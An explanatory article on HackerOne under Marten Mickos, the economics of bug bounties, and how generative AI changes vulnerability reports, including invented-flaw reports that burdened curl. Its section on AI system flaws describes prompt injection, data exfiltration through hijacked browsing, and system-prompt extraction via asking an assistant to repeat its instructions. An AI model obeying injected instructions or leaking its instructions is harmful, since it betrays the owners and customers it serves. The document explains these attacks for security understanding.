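# Marten Mickos on how generative AI changes bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure

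## Who is Marten Mickos, and how does a bug bounty work?

A bug bounty is a program in which an organization pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report in its software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. The outsiders are hackers who have permission to look for these flaws, also called ethical hackers or security researchers. Marten Mickos, a Finnish software executive, spent nine years running HackerOne, a San Francisco company that operates bug bounties for other organizations. In 2023 and 2024 he argued that generative AI (systems that write text and code) would create more software to test, add new kinds of flaws and make hackers more productive, and that humans would remain in charge.

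Mickos came to security from outside the field. He had been chief executive of MySQL, an open-source database company that Sun Microsystems bought for $1 billion in 2008, and then of Eucalyptus, a cloud software company that Hewlett-Packard bought in 2014. He joined HackerOne in November 2015, when it was three years old. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, introduced him to the company, according to eWeek's *HackerOne Names Open-Source Veteran Marten Mickos as CEO* (2015). Benchmark had invested in both Eucalyptus and HackerOne. Kara Sprague, previously chief product officer at the software company F5, succeeded him on November 4, 2024.

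In his retirement letter, *HackerOne's Next Stage of Growth*, Mickos said he would remain on the board, and HackerOne (2024) announced a "strategic advisory role" for him when it named Sprague. He no longer sits on the board. He is not among the seven directors on HackerOne's 2026 leadership page, and he was already missing from its 2025 list. It is less clear whether he still advises the company. On his Bluesky profile in November 2025, Mickos (2025) mentioned HackerOne only as a place he used to run and described his current work as serving the chief executives of AI startups. He also teaches entrepreneurs in Finland. In Aalto University's *Building Founder School from the Start*, the school's manager names him as entrepreneur in residence on its small core team.

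Mickos brought to HackerOne a conviction from open-source software, where anyone may read the code and suggest fixes. "There is always more brain power outside your organization than inside it," he told Bacon in *An Interview With HackerOne CEO, Marten Mickos*. In 2015 he made the point more strongly, telling eWeek that a large group of people could find "bugs that no software or robot can find."

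### The path of a report

In an invented example, an online shop opens a bounty program on HackerOne and publishes its rules: which of its sites hackers may test, what it pays for flaws of each severity, and a promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. A hacker notices that the shop's review form accepts computer code as well as ordinary text. The site saves the code, which then runs in the browser of every customer who opens the review. An attacker could use this flaw, called stored cross-site scripting, to take over customers' accounts.

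The hacker writes up the flaw and submits the report through HackerOne's website. In a guide to its triage service, HackerOne (2025) advised hackers to open with a short summary, give steps that let someone else reproduce the flaw, add screenshots and explain the security impact, meaning what an attacker would gain. Nabeel Ahmad, a HackerOne analyst, said in the guide that a report with no security impact is not eligible for a bounty.

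The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone fixes the flaw or pays for it. Customers can pay HackerOne to do this. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, one of its analysts explained that every report to customers who do goes first to HackerOne's team, which removes the invalid, duplicate and inconsequential ones and passes on the valid ones. In the shop example, an analyst would follow the hacker's steps, post a harmless script in a review and see whether it runs.

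The customer then checks the report again. Security staff at GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, follow a written procedure, *HackerOne Process*, whose rule for HackerOne's validation is "trust but verify." They investigate the flaw themselves, using a separate workspace to reproduce it, and rule out duplicates and anything outside the program's scope. If the report is valid, they calculate a severity score, open a repair ticket with a due date and change the report's status to "Triaged." The report gets this label only after both HackerOne and GitLab have triaged it.

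Reports that fail one of these checks close under other labels, and most of the labels move the hacker's reputation score, which is HackerOne's measure of how likely that person's findings are to be worth acting on. The outcomes, from HackerOne's *Report States*, are these:

| Closed as | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The flaw was real and the customer has fixed it | +7 |
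| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | None |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the customer already knew of it | +2, none or −5, depending on the original report |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid flaw that anyone can reproduce | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive, incomprehensible or an advertisement | −10 |

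If the analyst cannot reproduce the flaw and the hacker does not supply the missing details within 30 days, the report is closed as "informative", which does not lower the hacker's score.

The report is valid, so the shop pays the hacker through HackerOne, by credit card or from a prepaid balance. HackerOne handles the tax forms. Some programs pay when they confirm a flaw, and others wait until they fix it. The shop's developers change the form so that it no longer runs code, and the hacker may then test the fix. If the attack still works, the report can go back to "Triaged"; otherwise it closes as resolved.

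Publication comes last, and many reports never get that far. HackerOne runs a public feed of hacker activity called Hacktivity, and its customers can request a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the standard public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The program's rules determine whether and when the hacker may write about the flaw. The security firm Halborn points out in *VDP vs Bug Bounty* that a bounty program may forbid it through a non-disclosure agreement.

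### Programs that pay nothing

A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel through which outsiders may report flaws. Most of these programs offer only thanks and public credit, not money. HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* likened the difference between disclosure programs and bug bounties to that between volunteer and professional work. Some disclosure programs send T-shirts and water bottles, which HackerOne counts as thanks and not as an incentive.

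The core of a disclosure program is a written policy. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* divides it into five parts: a statement of purpose, the scope, a promise not to penalize finders, instructions for sending a report, and an explanation of how the organization will evaluate it, which can include when finders may publish. The promise, known as safe harbor, matters because many countries define illegal hacking so broadly that a person who stumbles on a flaw and reports it may be in legal danger.

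HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* explains that higher bounties attract more skilled hackers, while unpaid programs get less attention. A bounty program usually names particular targets and sets a reward for each level of severity. An organization that doesn't pay for reports can afford to accept them on far more of its systems.

The US government treats the unpaid program as the baseline. Directive BOD 20-01, issued by the cybersecurity agency CISA, requires federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy. CISA runs a shared reporting platform for them, and according to its *VDP Platform FAQ* (2025), bounties are optional and each agency must fund its own payouts. Google warns in its guide to setting up a disclosure program that outside researchers are good at finding complex and obscure flaws, but using them to find basic ones that an organization's own staff could have caught first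 wastes resources. The waste is greater when the organization pays a bounty for each basic flaw.

### Paying for results

HackerOne has changed how it makes money since Mickos arrived, when it took a commission on bounties. Darrow (2015), in *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne*, reported that the company collected 20% of what customers paid in bounties, or $200 on a $1,000 bounty, and let them use its software free. Customers had by then paid hackers nearly $5 million, so a 20% commission on all of it would have been just under $1 million.

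Today customers sign a contract in advance. *HackerOne*, the company's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online software store, gives a price of $500,000 for twelve months, with no refunds and a further fee for rewards beyond what the contract covers. Few customers may pay exactly that, because large buyers often negotiate and can ask for a private offer. HackerOne's *Spend Tracker* describes a dashboard where customers can compare their bounty spending with the tier they have bought.

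Vincent Liu, chief executive of the security firm Bishop Fox, interviewed Mickos in about 2017 for the firm's *Bug Bounties & Beyond*. Mickos, whose company sold bug bounty services, made an economic case for them. He said customers pay for results, so they know the cost will rise only if hackers find real vulnerabilities.

Mickos had complained to Bacon that the security industry frightened customers into paying billions for "little more than a heap of false positives," or alarms about flaws that don't exist. A conventional penetration test, in which hired testers examine a system for an agreed time, has a related drawback: the customer pays for the testers' hours whatever they find. HackerOne also sells these tests and charges by the hour. In a bug bounty, by contrast, a hacker who searches for a month and finds nothing gets nothing, as does one who finds a real flaw a day after somebody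 else. The hackers, rather than the customer, bear the risk of a fruitless search. On the 2015 terms, Mickos's claim also held for HackerOne's fee, because a program that paid no bounties owed no commission.

But someone has to find out which results are real, and that work costs money whether or not the answer is yes. A simple formula for the cost of a program has two terms:

Total cost = (valid reports × average bounty) + (all reports × cost of triage per report)

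Mickos's claim is true of the first term. The second grows with every report that arrives, good or bad.

Suppose a hypothetical program receives 100 reports in a year, of which 25 are valid. It pays an average bounty of $1,000 per valid report, and triage costs $100 for every report in staff time or fees. Bounties come to $25,000 and triage to $10,000, for a total of $35,000. That is an average of $1,400 per valid report, of which the hacker receives $1,000. Each additional worthless report adds $100 to the bill without helping the customer find a new flaw.

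Dividing the formula by the number of valid reports shows what drives the extra $400:

Cost per valid report = average bounty + (cost of triage per report ÷ share of reports that are valid)

When one report in four is valid, the customer pays for four checks to find one real flaw. At one in ten, it would pay for ten, and triage would cost as much as the bounty. So it matters a lot to this business whether AI increases the number of bad reports faster than the number of good ones. An unpaid disclosure program also has this problem. It pays no bounties, so triage is its entire cost under the formula.

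The formula is crude. It assumes every report takes equally long to check, though an obvious duplicate may take a few minutes and a subtle flaw a few days. It also leaves out the time developers spend on repairs and the fixed price of a contract, which a customer owes even if hackers find nothing that year.

The contract determines who bears the second term. A customer that triages its own reports has to deal with every bad one itself. A customer that pays HackerOne a flat fee for triage may hardly notice them. Jasyn Voshell, who directs product security at Zebra Technologies, said in HackerOne's guide that the company gets "nearly zero false positives" from the service. That is a testimonial in a sales document, but it fits the way the service works, since HackerOne's analysts see the bad reports first. The analysts still have to check those reports, and customers pay for that work through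 the fee or wait longer when the analysts fall behind. GitLab's second round of checking also takes its own employees' time.

HackerOne's guide describes a triage team of more than 45 analysts who handle over 16,000 reports a month, which is roughly 350 per analyst, or about 17 every working day. Reports that lead nowhere have traditionally taken up "extensive time," according to the guide, because an analyst has to read each one, reject it and tell the hacker why.

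## What did Mickos say generative AI would change?

Mickos said little in public about generative AI, and most of it dates from his last year or so at HackerOne. He explained his reasoning about AI most fully in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge in Cybersecurity*, a post on the company's website. The post is undated, but in it Mickos quotes a speech given "this year" at the hacker conference DEF CON by Craig Martell, then the US Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. Martell spoke there in August 2023, so the post is probably from that autumn. Mickos was celebrating a total of $300 million in rewards to hackers, and much of the text is advertising.

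*The global cybersecurity crisis* (Horton, 2023), published on November 2, includes an interview with Mickos. He mentioned generative AI only when citing a survey figure about hackers' specialties. He talked mainly about companies' distrust of hackers, and said of testing by people that "you simply cannot achieve the same results through any other means."

Mickos made two more short statements in May 2024. In his retirement letter, he wrote that AI was bringing an "industry phase shift." At RSA, a large security conference, he recorded a video of less than three minutes for the New York Stock Exchange, *HackerOne CEO Marten Mickos on Outmatching Cybercriminals*. He said in it that "humans stand a level above AI" and that "you always need a human in the loop."

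He spoke at more length on Slice of Technology, an AI podcast that Jared S. Taylor hosts with the conference company HumanX. The episode was out by November 5, 2024, the day after Sprague replaced him. HumanX's written summary quotes only a few phrases, so most of what he said there is available only in paraphrase.

Since then he has written about AI mainly as an investor or adviser might, in posts about bubbles and the financing of AI companies. On November 6, 2025, Mickos wrote on Bluesky, "Think of AI as a tool, not as a worker," but he was not discussing bug bounties. The post linked to an article with nearly the same words in its subtitle. Eric Ries interviewed him about his career after he left HackerOne, and the topics listed in LTSE's *Curated conversations* do not include AI. There is no known public statement by Mickos on low-quality AI-written reports, nor any from 2026 on AI and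 bug bounties.

### More code to test

Mickos's simplest argument was that tools such as GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, were producing source code at a rapidly growing rate. New code contains new flaws, so, he wrote in the 2023 post, "there is even more code to review and test."

In the podcast, Mickos said it was "nearly an inhuman task" to review all the inputs and work out which ones mattered. He expected AI to help with the sorting, though it would also add to the work.

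The argument shows that there will be more testing to do, but not that people will do it. If a company uses AI to write twice as much code and the rate of flaws stays the same, it has twice as many flaws, but it could also use AI to look for them. Mickos did not explain in the post why the extra work would go to outside hackers.

HackerOne gave a reason in a 2026 opinion piece for Infosecurity Magazine. It argued that when one model writes, reviews and approves code, nobody has checked the work independently, and the model is likely to miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing. This is a good argument for an outside check, but HackerOne accepted in the same piece that either a person or a different model could do it.

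### A company's own AI

In the podcast, Mickos granted that "evil empires" might misuse AI, but he thought the greater danger often lay with organizations that failed to test their own AI systems. In an invented example, a shop's website chatbot answers one customer's question with another customer's address. The shop had never tried to make the chatbot fail before customers used it, and the address leaked without any attacker.

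HackerOne sells AI red teaming, which means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave. According to Mickos's post, the company ran its first such exercise about two years earlier, looking for algorithmic bias on a leading social media platform. In 2023 it was testing whether another customer's image generator would produce unacceptable pictures. The risk he had in mind was wider than data theft, since neither exercise was about break-ins.

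He therefore advised companies to begin their first 90 days with AI in their security work by red-teaming the AI tools they already have. He said they should keep the security practices built up over decades, look for ways AI could improve them, and apply the same rigor and control to anything new. He also warned about hallucinations, in which an AI system produces false information, though he thought they were becoming less common.

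The advice is sensible but rather general. HumanX's summary gives no schedule within the 90 days and no figures to support ranking carelessness above hostile use. The ranking is also hard to test, because attackers often need a flaw that somebody else left behind, so one incident can count as both carelessness and hostile use. Hostile use has become more serious since he spoke. *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026), by Ali Ahmed and Rudy Hirschheim of Louisiana State University's business school, describes a case that Google's threat researchers reported. Attackers used an AI system to find a previously unknown flaw, write a working exploit for it and prepare a large-scale attack.

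### An "industry phase shift"

Mickos expected AI to "catapult HackerOne forward." In the retirement letter, he used this prediction to explain why the company needed a chief executive who would stay for many more years, but he gave no reasons for it. The reasons are in the 2023 post. AI companies had signed up as customers and existing customers were adding AI systems to their bounty programs, so there would be more to test. HackerOne was also building AI features to make hackers more productive.

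Some later figures fit the prediction. Sprague told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that growth sped up in the third quarter. HackerOne put the half-year total at more than $47 million. These payouts are the hackers' income, and because HackerOne now sells contracts in advance instead of relying on a commission, their growth does not show how much the company has gained.

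Sprague also expected the gains to be uneven. AI finds familiar kinds of flaws cheaply, so programs have less reason to pay people for them. Companies benefit from this change, but hackers who earn their living from routine findings may lose income.

### Whether people find more flaws than AI

"Humans stand a level above AI" could mean that people find flaws that machines miss, or that people should decide what to do about a flaw, whether a person or a machine found it. Mickos's remark in the video fits both readings. He had told Horton that no other method could match hackers, which supports the first reading, although he was comparing hackers with the security tools and in-house testing of 2023. A "human in the loop" is usually someone who approves what a machine does, which supports the second.

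Mickos expected AI to replace some jobs and create others. In the podcast he compared its arrival to that of traffic lights, which replaced the police officers who used to stand at intersections. The comparison is compatible with humans staying in charge, since people still decide how long a light stays red, but it is less reassuring for people whose jobs AI could replace.

His colleagues made the claim about finding flaws more bluntly than he did. In a November 2024 HackerOne press release, security chief Chris Evans said even the most sophisticated automation "can't match the ingenuity of human intelligence." A few months later the company wrote rules for hackbots, which are AI agents that search for flaws and report them with little or no human help. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, co-founder Michiel Prins answered the question of whether they were replacing security researchers with "Absolutely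 not." He argued that hackbots could scan broadly and quickly but lacked the creativity and grasp of context to understand and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

The results Prins collected from hackbot developers were already good. PropertyGPT's team reported that the tool had detected 26 of 37 known flaws and attacks and found 12 new flaws, earning $8,256 in bounties. XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, had reached 11th place in HackerOne's US ranking after 65 reports, 20 of them on critical flaws. It later became the first non-human to top that ranking, with 285 reported vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

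Prins's reason soon became outdated. In its Infosecurity Magazine piece, HackerOne acknowledged that the most advanced models could find vulnerabilities and chain exploits together on their own. One such model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organizations. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that Anthropic said had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that it had also found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities.

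The internet company Cloudflare provides the most direct comparison with a bug bounty. Ahmed and Hirschheim said Cloudflare found 2,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview within a month. Its bounty program had reportedly led to 359 fixes since 2014, costing more than $500,000, or about $1,400 per fix. The two counts are not equivalent, because the bounty figure includes only flaws that were fixed. Outside hackers also usually see only what a company exposes to them, and they look for flaws its staff have missed. Even so, the AI's total was more than five times as large, and it took a month instead of twelve years.

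HackerOne's remaining argument is about variety. Zorz asked Sprague whether a company built on the idea that many eyes find more bugs would start to look outdated once some of the eyes were machines. She replied that a crowd is valuable for its different perspectives, and that extra models might add little variety if they had learned from similar data and were examining the same targets. HackerOne's opinion piece argued that people who all rely on a few models will miss the same things.

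Suppose ten hackers test a website and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten rely on the same model and always succeed or fail together, the probability is 20%.

Real cases lie in between. Two people can point the same model at different parts of a system, and human hackers also share blind spots. The strength of the argument depends on how much the models' findings overlap, and HackerOne's piece gave no figure for that overlap. HackerOne cited rising payouts as evidence that AI was not displacing researchers. But under Prins's rules, a hackbot's operator earns the same bounty as someone who finds the flaw by hand, so the total includes money for flaws that AI found.

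The better evidence for a human advantage concerns weaknesses that depend on how a business operates. Sprague said AI was less reliable with these, and one of her examples was a refund process that someone can abuse. A shop might let customers pay half price with a coupon, then refund the full price when they return the goods. The code may do what its programmers intended. To see the problem, a tester has to know what the shop wanted and imagine what a dishonest customer would do. Sprague would not say how long people would keep this advantage, and she runs a company that benefits if customers believe in it.

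The strong version of the claim, that nothing else can match hackers, is out of date. At Cloudflare, AI found far more flaws than the crowd of hackers had. People may still be better at finding flaws that depend on a business's intentions, but that is a much narrower range than Mickos described to Horton.

### Who decides what to do about a flaw

Mickos's view is easier to defend if he meant that people should stay in charge of the decisions. Prins made this a rule for hackbots. A human expert had to investigate, validate and confirm each finding before submitting it, and the operator was responsible for what the bot did. Prins wrote that hackbots must not operate fully autonomously "yet," so he did not present the rule as permanent.

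Some findings can be checked without human judgment. XBOW confirms its findings with deterministic software, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. For the shop's review form, a program could post a harmless script, open the page and record whether the script ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, recommended this approach because he did not trust language models to determine whether a vulnerability was real.

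Such a test can establish that a flaw exists, but not how much it matters to the business or what the company should fix first. Sprague thought people would remain a substantial part of that work. HackerOne argued similarly in its opinion piece that AI could draft a patch but should not certify it.

Anthropic's own figures show how much work remains after a model finds a possible bug. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reported that Mythos had found 23,019 bugs, of which 6,202 had received or were likely to receive a high or critical rating. More than 1,500 of those had proved genuine so far. Anthropic expected up to 3,900 to do so, which means that more than a third of the 6,202 would not prove genuine even on its highest estimate. Developers had patched almost 100.

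Keeping people in the loop therefore has a drawback, which Mickos did not discuss in these statements. HackerOne reported that its customers cut the time they took to fix critical vulnerabilities by roughly 70% over a year, but their backlog of unresolved ones still grew because discovery sped up even more. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said the main challenge had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them before attackers could use them.

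Ahmed and Hirschheim explained why fixes are slow. Somebody has to understand old code, design a safe patch and test it in different environments without creating new flaws. The organization then has to complete a legal review, coordinate with suppliers and assess the effect on customers. Some weaknesses are design decisions, so the owner has to rebuild part of the system to remove them. They also noted that a lone attacker can adopt AI more easily than an organization that must first change its procedures.

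## What do HackerOne's reports show about hackers using AI and about flaws in AI systems?

Most hackers on HackerOne now use AI, and they increasingly look for flaws in AI systems. In its latest annual report, HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports of all kinds and $89.1 million in bounties between July 2025 and June 2026. Valid reports about AI systems grew 222% in two years. Sprague told Zorz that 85% of the researchers in the accompanying survey were building their AI skills.

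The 2026 edition is the tenth in the series, which HackerOne used to call the *Hacker-Powered Security Report* and now calls the *Security Research Report*.

### How HackerOne makes the report

HackerOne counts the valid reports and payments that pass through its own website over twelve months. It also surveys hackers and the people who manage security at large organizations. The survey samples have varied a lot, as the methodology notes in HackerOne's *2023 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition make clear:

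| Edition | Hackers who answered | Organizations that answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,384, all active on the site in the previous 30 days | 42 customers |
| 2025 | 1,825, all with a valid report since June 2024 | 99 customers |
| 2026 | 408 active researchers | 111 security leaders, not only from customers |

The website's records are better evidence than the surveys because they don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. The surveys can show roughly what HackerOne's current users do and think. The 408 researchers chose whether to answer, and people interested in AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it, so the 85% figure could be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about 3.5 percentage points.

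The customer surveys are even weaker evidence. In 2023, 91% of customers surveyed (about 38 of 42 organizations) said hackers gave them more valuable reports than AI or scanning tools did. All 42 had already chosen to work with hackers.

HackerOne's survey samples leave out some of the hackers most relevant to this question. People who lost income because AI took over routine findings may have left the site. In 2025 HackerOne surveyed only researchers with at least one valid report, so its figures exclude people who use AI to submit only invalid reports.

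Comparisons between years also need care. In the 2025 edition, HackerOne described a sharp shift in customers' attitudes, with 78% saying their concern about AI risks had grown, whereas only 48% had ranked generative AI among their top risks a year earlier. The two figures come from different questions put to different people. The 48% came from a survey of 500 security professionals, described in HackerOne's *Nearly Half of Security Professionals Agree GenAI Is One of Their Biggest Security Risks* (2024).

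### From plans to everyday use

In 2023, 53% of hackers told HackerOne that they were using generative AI in some way, but only 14% considered it a significant tool. In a survey that year by Bugcrowd, a rival bug bounty company, half of respondents used it to automate tasks and 36% to identify vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ethical Hackers Reveal How They Use Generative AI*.

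ITPro's *Two-thirds of ethical hackers using generative AI in bug hunting* misreported a finding from HackerOne's 2023 survey by stating that 61% of hackers were "actively using and developing" AI hacking tools. In the survey report, those hackers "said they plan to use and develop" such tools, and HackerOne (2023) wrote "will use and develop" in its press release. Mickos also correctly wrote that hackers "plan to." ITPro's version is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 53% of hackers used generative AI at all.

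The 66% figure for writing better reports includes both hackers who already used AI for this and those who only intended to.

Many of the plans did not come true, or at least not quickly. In 2023, 62% of hackers planned to specialize in the ten main flaws in applications built on large language models, as listed by the software security group OWASP. Two years later, only 19% of surveyed researchers focused on AI systems, although that was up from 9% in 2024. In 2025, 23% were building or using an automated AI agent, the closest match to the tools that 61% had planned to use and develop. Different people answered each survey, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

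General use of AI did spread. HackerOne (2025) announced that 70% of researchers used AI tools in their work. The figure in the full report is 67%, and it covers "AI or automation tools," which could include software without generative AI. SecurityBrief separately reported that 59% of researchers regularly used generative AI. None of these figures can be compared with the 2023 figure to measure growth, because "automation tools" is broader than generative AI and "regularly" is stricter than "in some way."

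In 2025, 69% of the researchers used AI to write reports, the most common use. Half used it to produce a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that an attack works, and 47% used it to write or refine the attack code. Only 32% used it for automated reconnaissance, the early search for systems worth testing.

In the McKinsey interview, Sprague said that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers were using frontier models, the most capable AI models available. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI to find each flaw they reported. In Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by April. Some of that increase could come from researchers becoming more willing to admit using AI.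 Wordfence also counts reports, not researchers, so a few prolific AI users could raise the share considerably.

### What AI has done to hackers' work

Reports from hackbots were still rare in 2025. HackerOne counted more than 560 valid ones, less than 1% of the roughly 84,900 valid reports on the site that year. Since 49% of hackbot reports were valid, the bots must have sent about 1,140 in total. They were best at finding simple flaws that follow a familiar pattern, such as basic forms of cross-site scripting.

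HackerOne's press release called these agents "fully autonomous", but Prins's rules required a human expert to confirm every finding before submitting it. Half of the reports failed, so either some operators skipped that step or their checks did not reliably predict what triage would accept. Some of the failed reports may have described real flaws that someone else had already reported, which an operator cannot always know.

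The count is out of date because HackerOne published it in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It also leaves out flaws that people found with AI's help, which are probably far more numerous.

Sprague told Zorz that 68% of researchers in the 2026 survey said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. In the survey, 72% said business logic flaws, such as the refund loophole, were the fastest-growing category.

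Harder work has not always paid better, though. Valid reports of business logic errors rose 19% in the 2025 edition while total rewards for them fell 5%, so the average reward per valid report dropped by about a fifth, to roughly $1,130. HackerOne concluded that customers were undervaluing these flaws. A hacker who moved into this area to avoid competing with AI would have faced more competition from other people.

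### What can go wrong in an AI system

HackerOne divides reports about AI systems into AI security reports, which describe ways to attack a system or its data, and AI safety reports, which describe harmful or unwanted output.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. Suppose the shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails. A hacker sends it a question about delivery times and adds a line telling it to sign the reply "Captain Banana." If the reply has that signature, the assistant has followed a stranger's instruction. The flaw exists because a language model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's email as text, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

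The signature is harmless, but the same method could do real damage if the assistant can open private files or visit websites. Joseph Thacker, a hacker who specializes in AI, gave a similar email example in Prins's *The Hacker Perspective on Generative AI and Cybersecurity*. He also described an attack that hijacks a model's web browsing feature to send private data to the attacker. Thacker thought the problem was probably solvable but acknowledged that the question was open. Valid reports of prompt injection rose 540% in the 2025 edition, a larger increase than for any other kind of AI flaw.

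**Leaked training data** comes from a model memorizing some of the text it learned from. If the shop trained its assistant on old customer messages, a hacker might type the beginning of a typical complaint and see the model complete it with a real customer's address. But a model can also make up a convincing address, so during triage someone has to check it against the shop's records before calling it a leak.

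An assistant can also reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its owner wrote for it. A customer might ask the shop's assistant to repeat everything it was told before the conversation began, and learn the largest discount it may offer. According to HackerOne, valid reports of this flaw grew 557% in the two years to 2026.

Some AI flaws are old flaws that hackers can exploit in a new way. If the shop displays its assistant's answers without checking them, a hacker may get the assistant to write code that runs in a customer's browser. This is cross-site scripting, as with the review form in the first section. HackerOne calls the failure to check the answers improper output handling, and reports of it rose 264% over the same two years.

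An AI system can produce **biased or harmful output** without anyone breaking into it. In 2021 Twitter held a contest through HackerOne to find bias in the software that cropped users' pictures. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by generating faces and altering them little by little to see which versions the software favored. These tended to be faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Kulynych had to compare many pictures that differed in only a few ways, because a single badly cropped photograph would have proved very little.

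Harmful output can be much quicker to demonstrate. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had hackers test whether a text-to-image tool would produce pictures that Snap considered unacceptable. Suppose a tester asks such a tool for a children's party poster and gets one that advertises beer. The tester needs only the request and the picture to report the problem.

The two exercises show why the word "vulnerability" doesn't quite fit some of these findings. A programmer can usually repair a review form and test the repair. But if Snap blocked one request, its tool could still produce the same picture when a user worded the request differently.

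### What companies pay for AI flaws

Early bounties for flaws in AI systems were small. In February 2024 HackerOne counted more than 1,200 reports about AI systems and $230,000 in bounties, or about $190 per report. The average bounty for all kinds of flaws was $1,048 in HackerOne's 2023 report.

By the 2024 edition, 55% of reported AI flaws were safety issues, according to Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools*. The average bounty was $401 for a safety report and $689 for a security report. Both are well above the $190 average calculated in February, possibly because that calculation includes reports that earned nothing.

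Help Net Security attributed the lower price of safety reports to a lower barrier to entry. A tester can often produce one by typing ordinary sentences until the system gives an answer its owner has forbidden. Finding a security flaw is more likely to require knowledge of how the model connects to databases, websites and other software. Companies can pay less for work that more people can do. The price is a poor measure of harm, however, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could hurt more people than one that reveals its system prompt.

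In the 2025 edition, valid AI reports increased by 210% and the total rewards for them by 339%, so the average reward per report must have risen by about 42% (4.39 ÷ 3.10 ≈ 1.42).

A change in the mix of reports explains only a small part of the rise in the average bounty. Security issues made up 65% of the added reports, and they earn higher bounties. If bounties had stayed at their 2024 averages, the new mix would have raised the overall average by about 7%. The rest of the rise suggests that companies were paying more for the same kind of report, or that hackers were finding more serious flaws. This estimate assumes that HackerOne sorted and counted AI reports the same way in both years.

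### How large the growth really is

An increase of 210% means that the number of valid AI reports slightly more than tripled, but it doesn't show how many there were. If hackers had sent 500 in the first year, they would have sent 1,550 in the next, less than 2% of all valid reports on HackerOne. If they had sent 2,000 in the first year, they would have sent 6,200 in the next, or about 7%. For comparison, the 2025 edition listed 13,197 valid reports of cross-site scripting, even after a 14% fall.

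Valid AI reports grew 210% in the year to mid-2025 and 222% in the two years to mid-2026. If HackerOne used the same starting point and definition for both figures, almost all of the growth would have come in the first year. For every 100 reports at the start, there would have been 310 after one year and 322 after two, an increase of only about 4% in the second year.

HackerOne may instead have changed what it counts. In its 2025 press release, it reported that 1,121 customer programs included AI in their scope, up 270% in a year, which implies about 300 the year before. Sprague told Zorz that the number of such programs had doubled in two years. Doubling from 300 would give only about 600 in 2026, far fewer than the 1,121 reported for 2025.

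A likely explanation is in the full 2025 report, which counted 1,121 programs with AI in scope "or with a valid AI report." That total included companies that had never invited hackers to test their AI, and the 2026 figure probably leaves them out. HackerOne also renamed some types of AI flaws between the two editions, which makes it more plausible that it changed how it counted AI reports. The slowdown could therefore be real or a result of new definitions, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

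## Has AI flooded bug bounties with bad reports, and can AI sort them?

AI-written reports swamped some bug bounties in 2025 and early 2026. Many of them, commonly called AI slop, described flaws that did not exist. Since about March 2026, researchers have also used AI to send far more reports of real flaws, which someone has to check and fix.

### How curl's reports changed

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Curl had run a bounty program on HackerOne since April 2019.

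In January 2024, Stenberg complained in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* about two reports of invented flaws. In one, a user claimed that the code changes for a serious curl flaw had leaked before their publication date. The user had consulted Bard, then Google's chatbot, and the report mixed up details of older flaws. Stenberg dismissed it quickly.

The other report took most of a day. It came from someone with a decent reputation on HackerOne, who claimed to have found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The report was neatly written and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found nothing and asked exactly where the overflow happened. After several more replies with invented details, he closed the report that afternoon.

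"Better crap is worse," he wrote. Under the cost formula from the first section, AI was raising both the number of reports and the cost of triaging each one.

In a May 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg said curl would ask every reporter about AI use and instantly ban anyone who sent slop. The project had not yet received one valid report made with AI's help. HackerOne was more lenient that month. It allowed hackers to use AI but said it would treat a report of an invented flaw as spam and deduct 10 reputation points. This policy was sensible because, as Stenberg himself had pointed out, some people use AI only to translate a genuine finding into English.

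In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports curl received were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, instead of six or seven. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg partly blamed AI, but he also suspected that hackers had already found the easy flaws, and he thought many reporters were exaggerating what they found.

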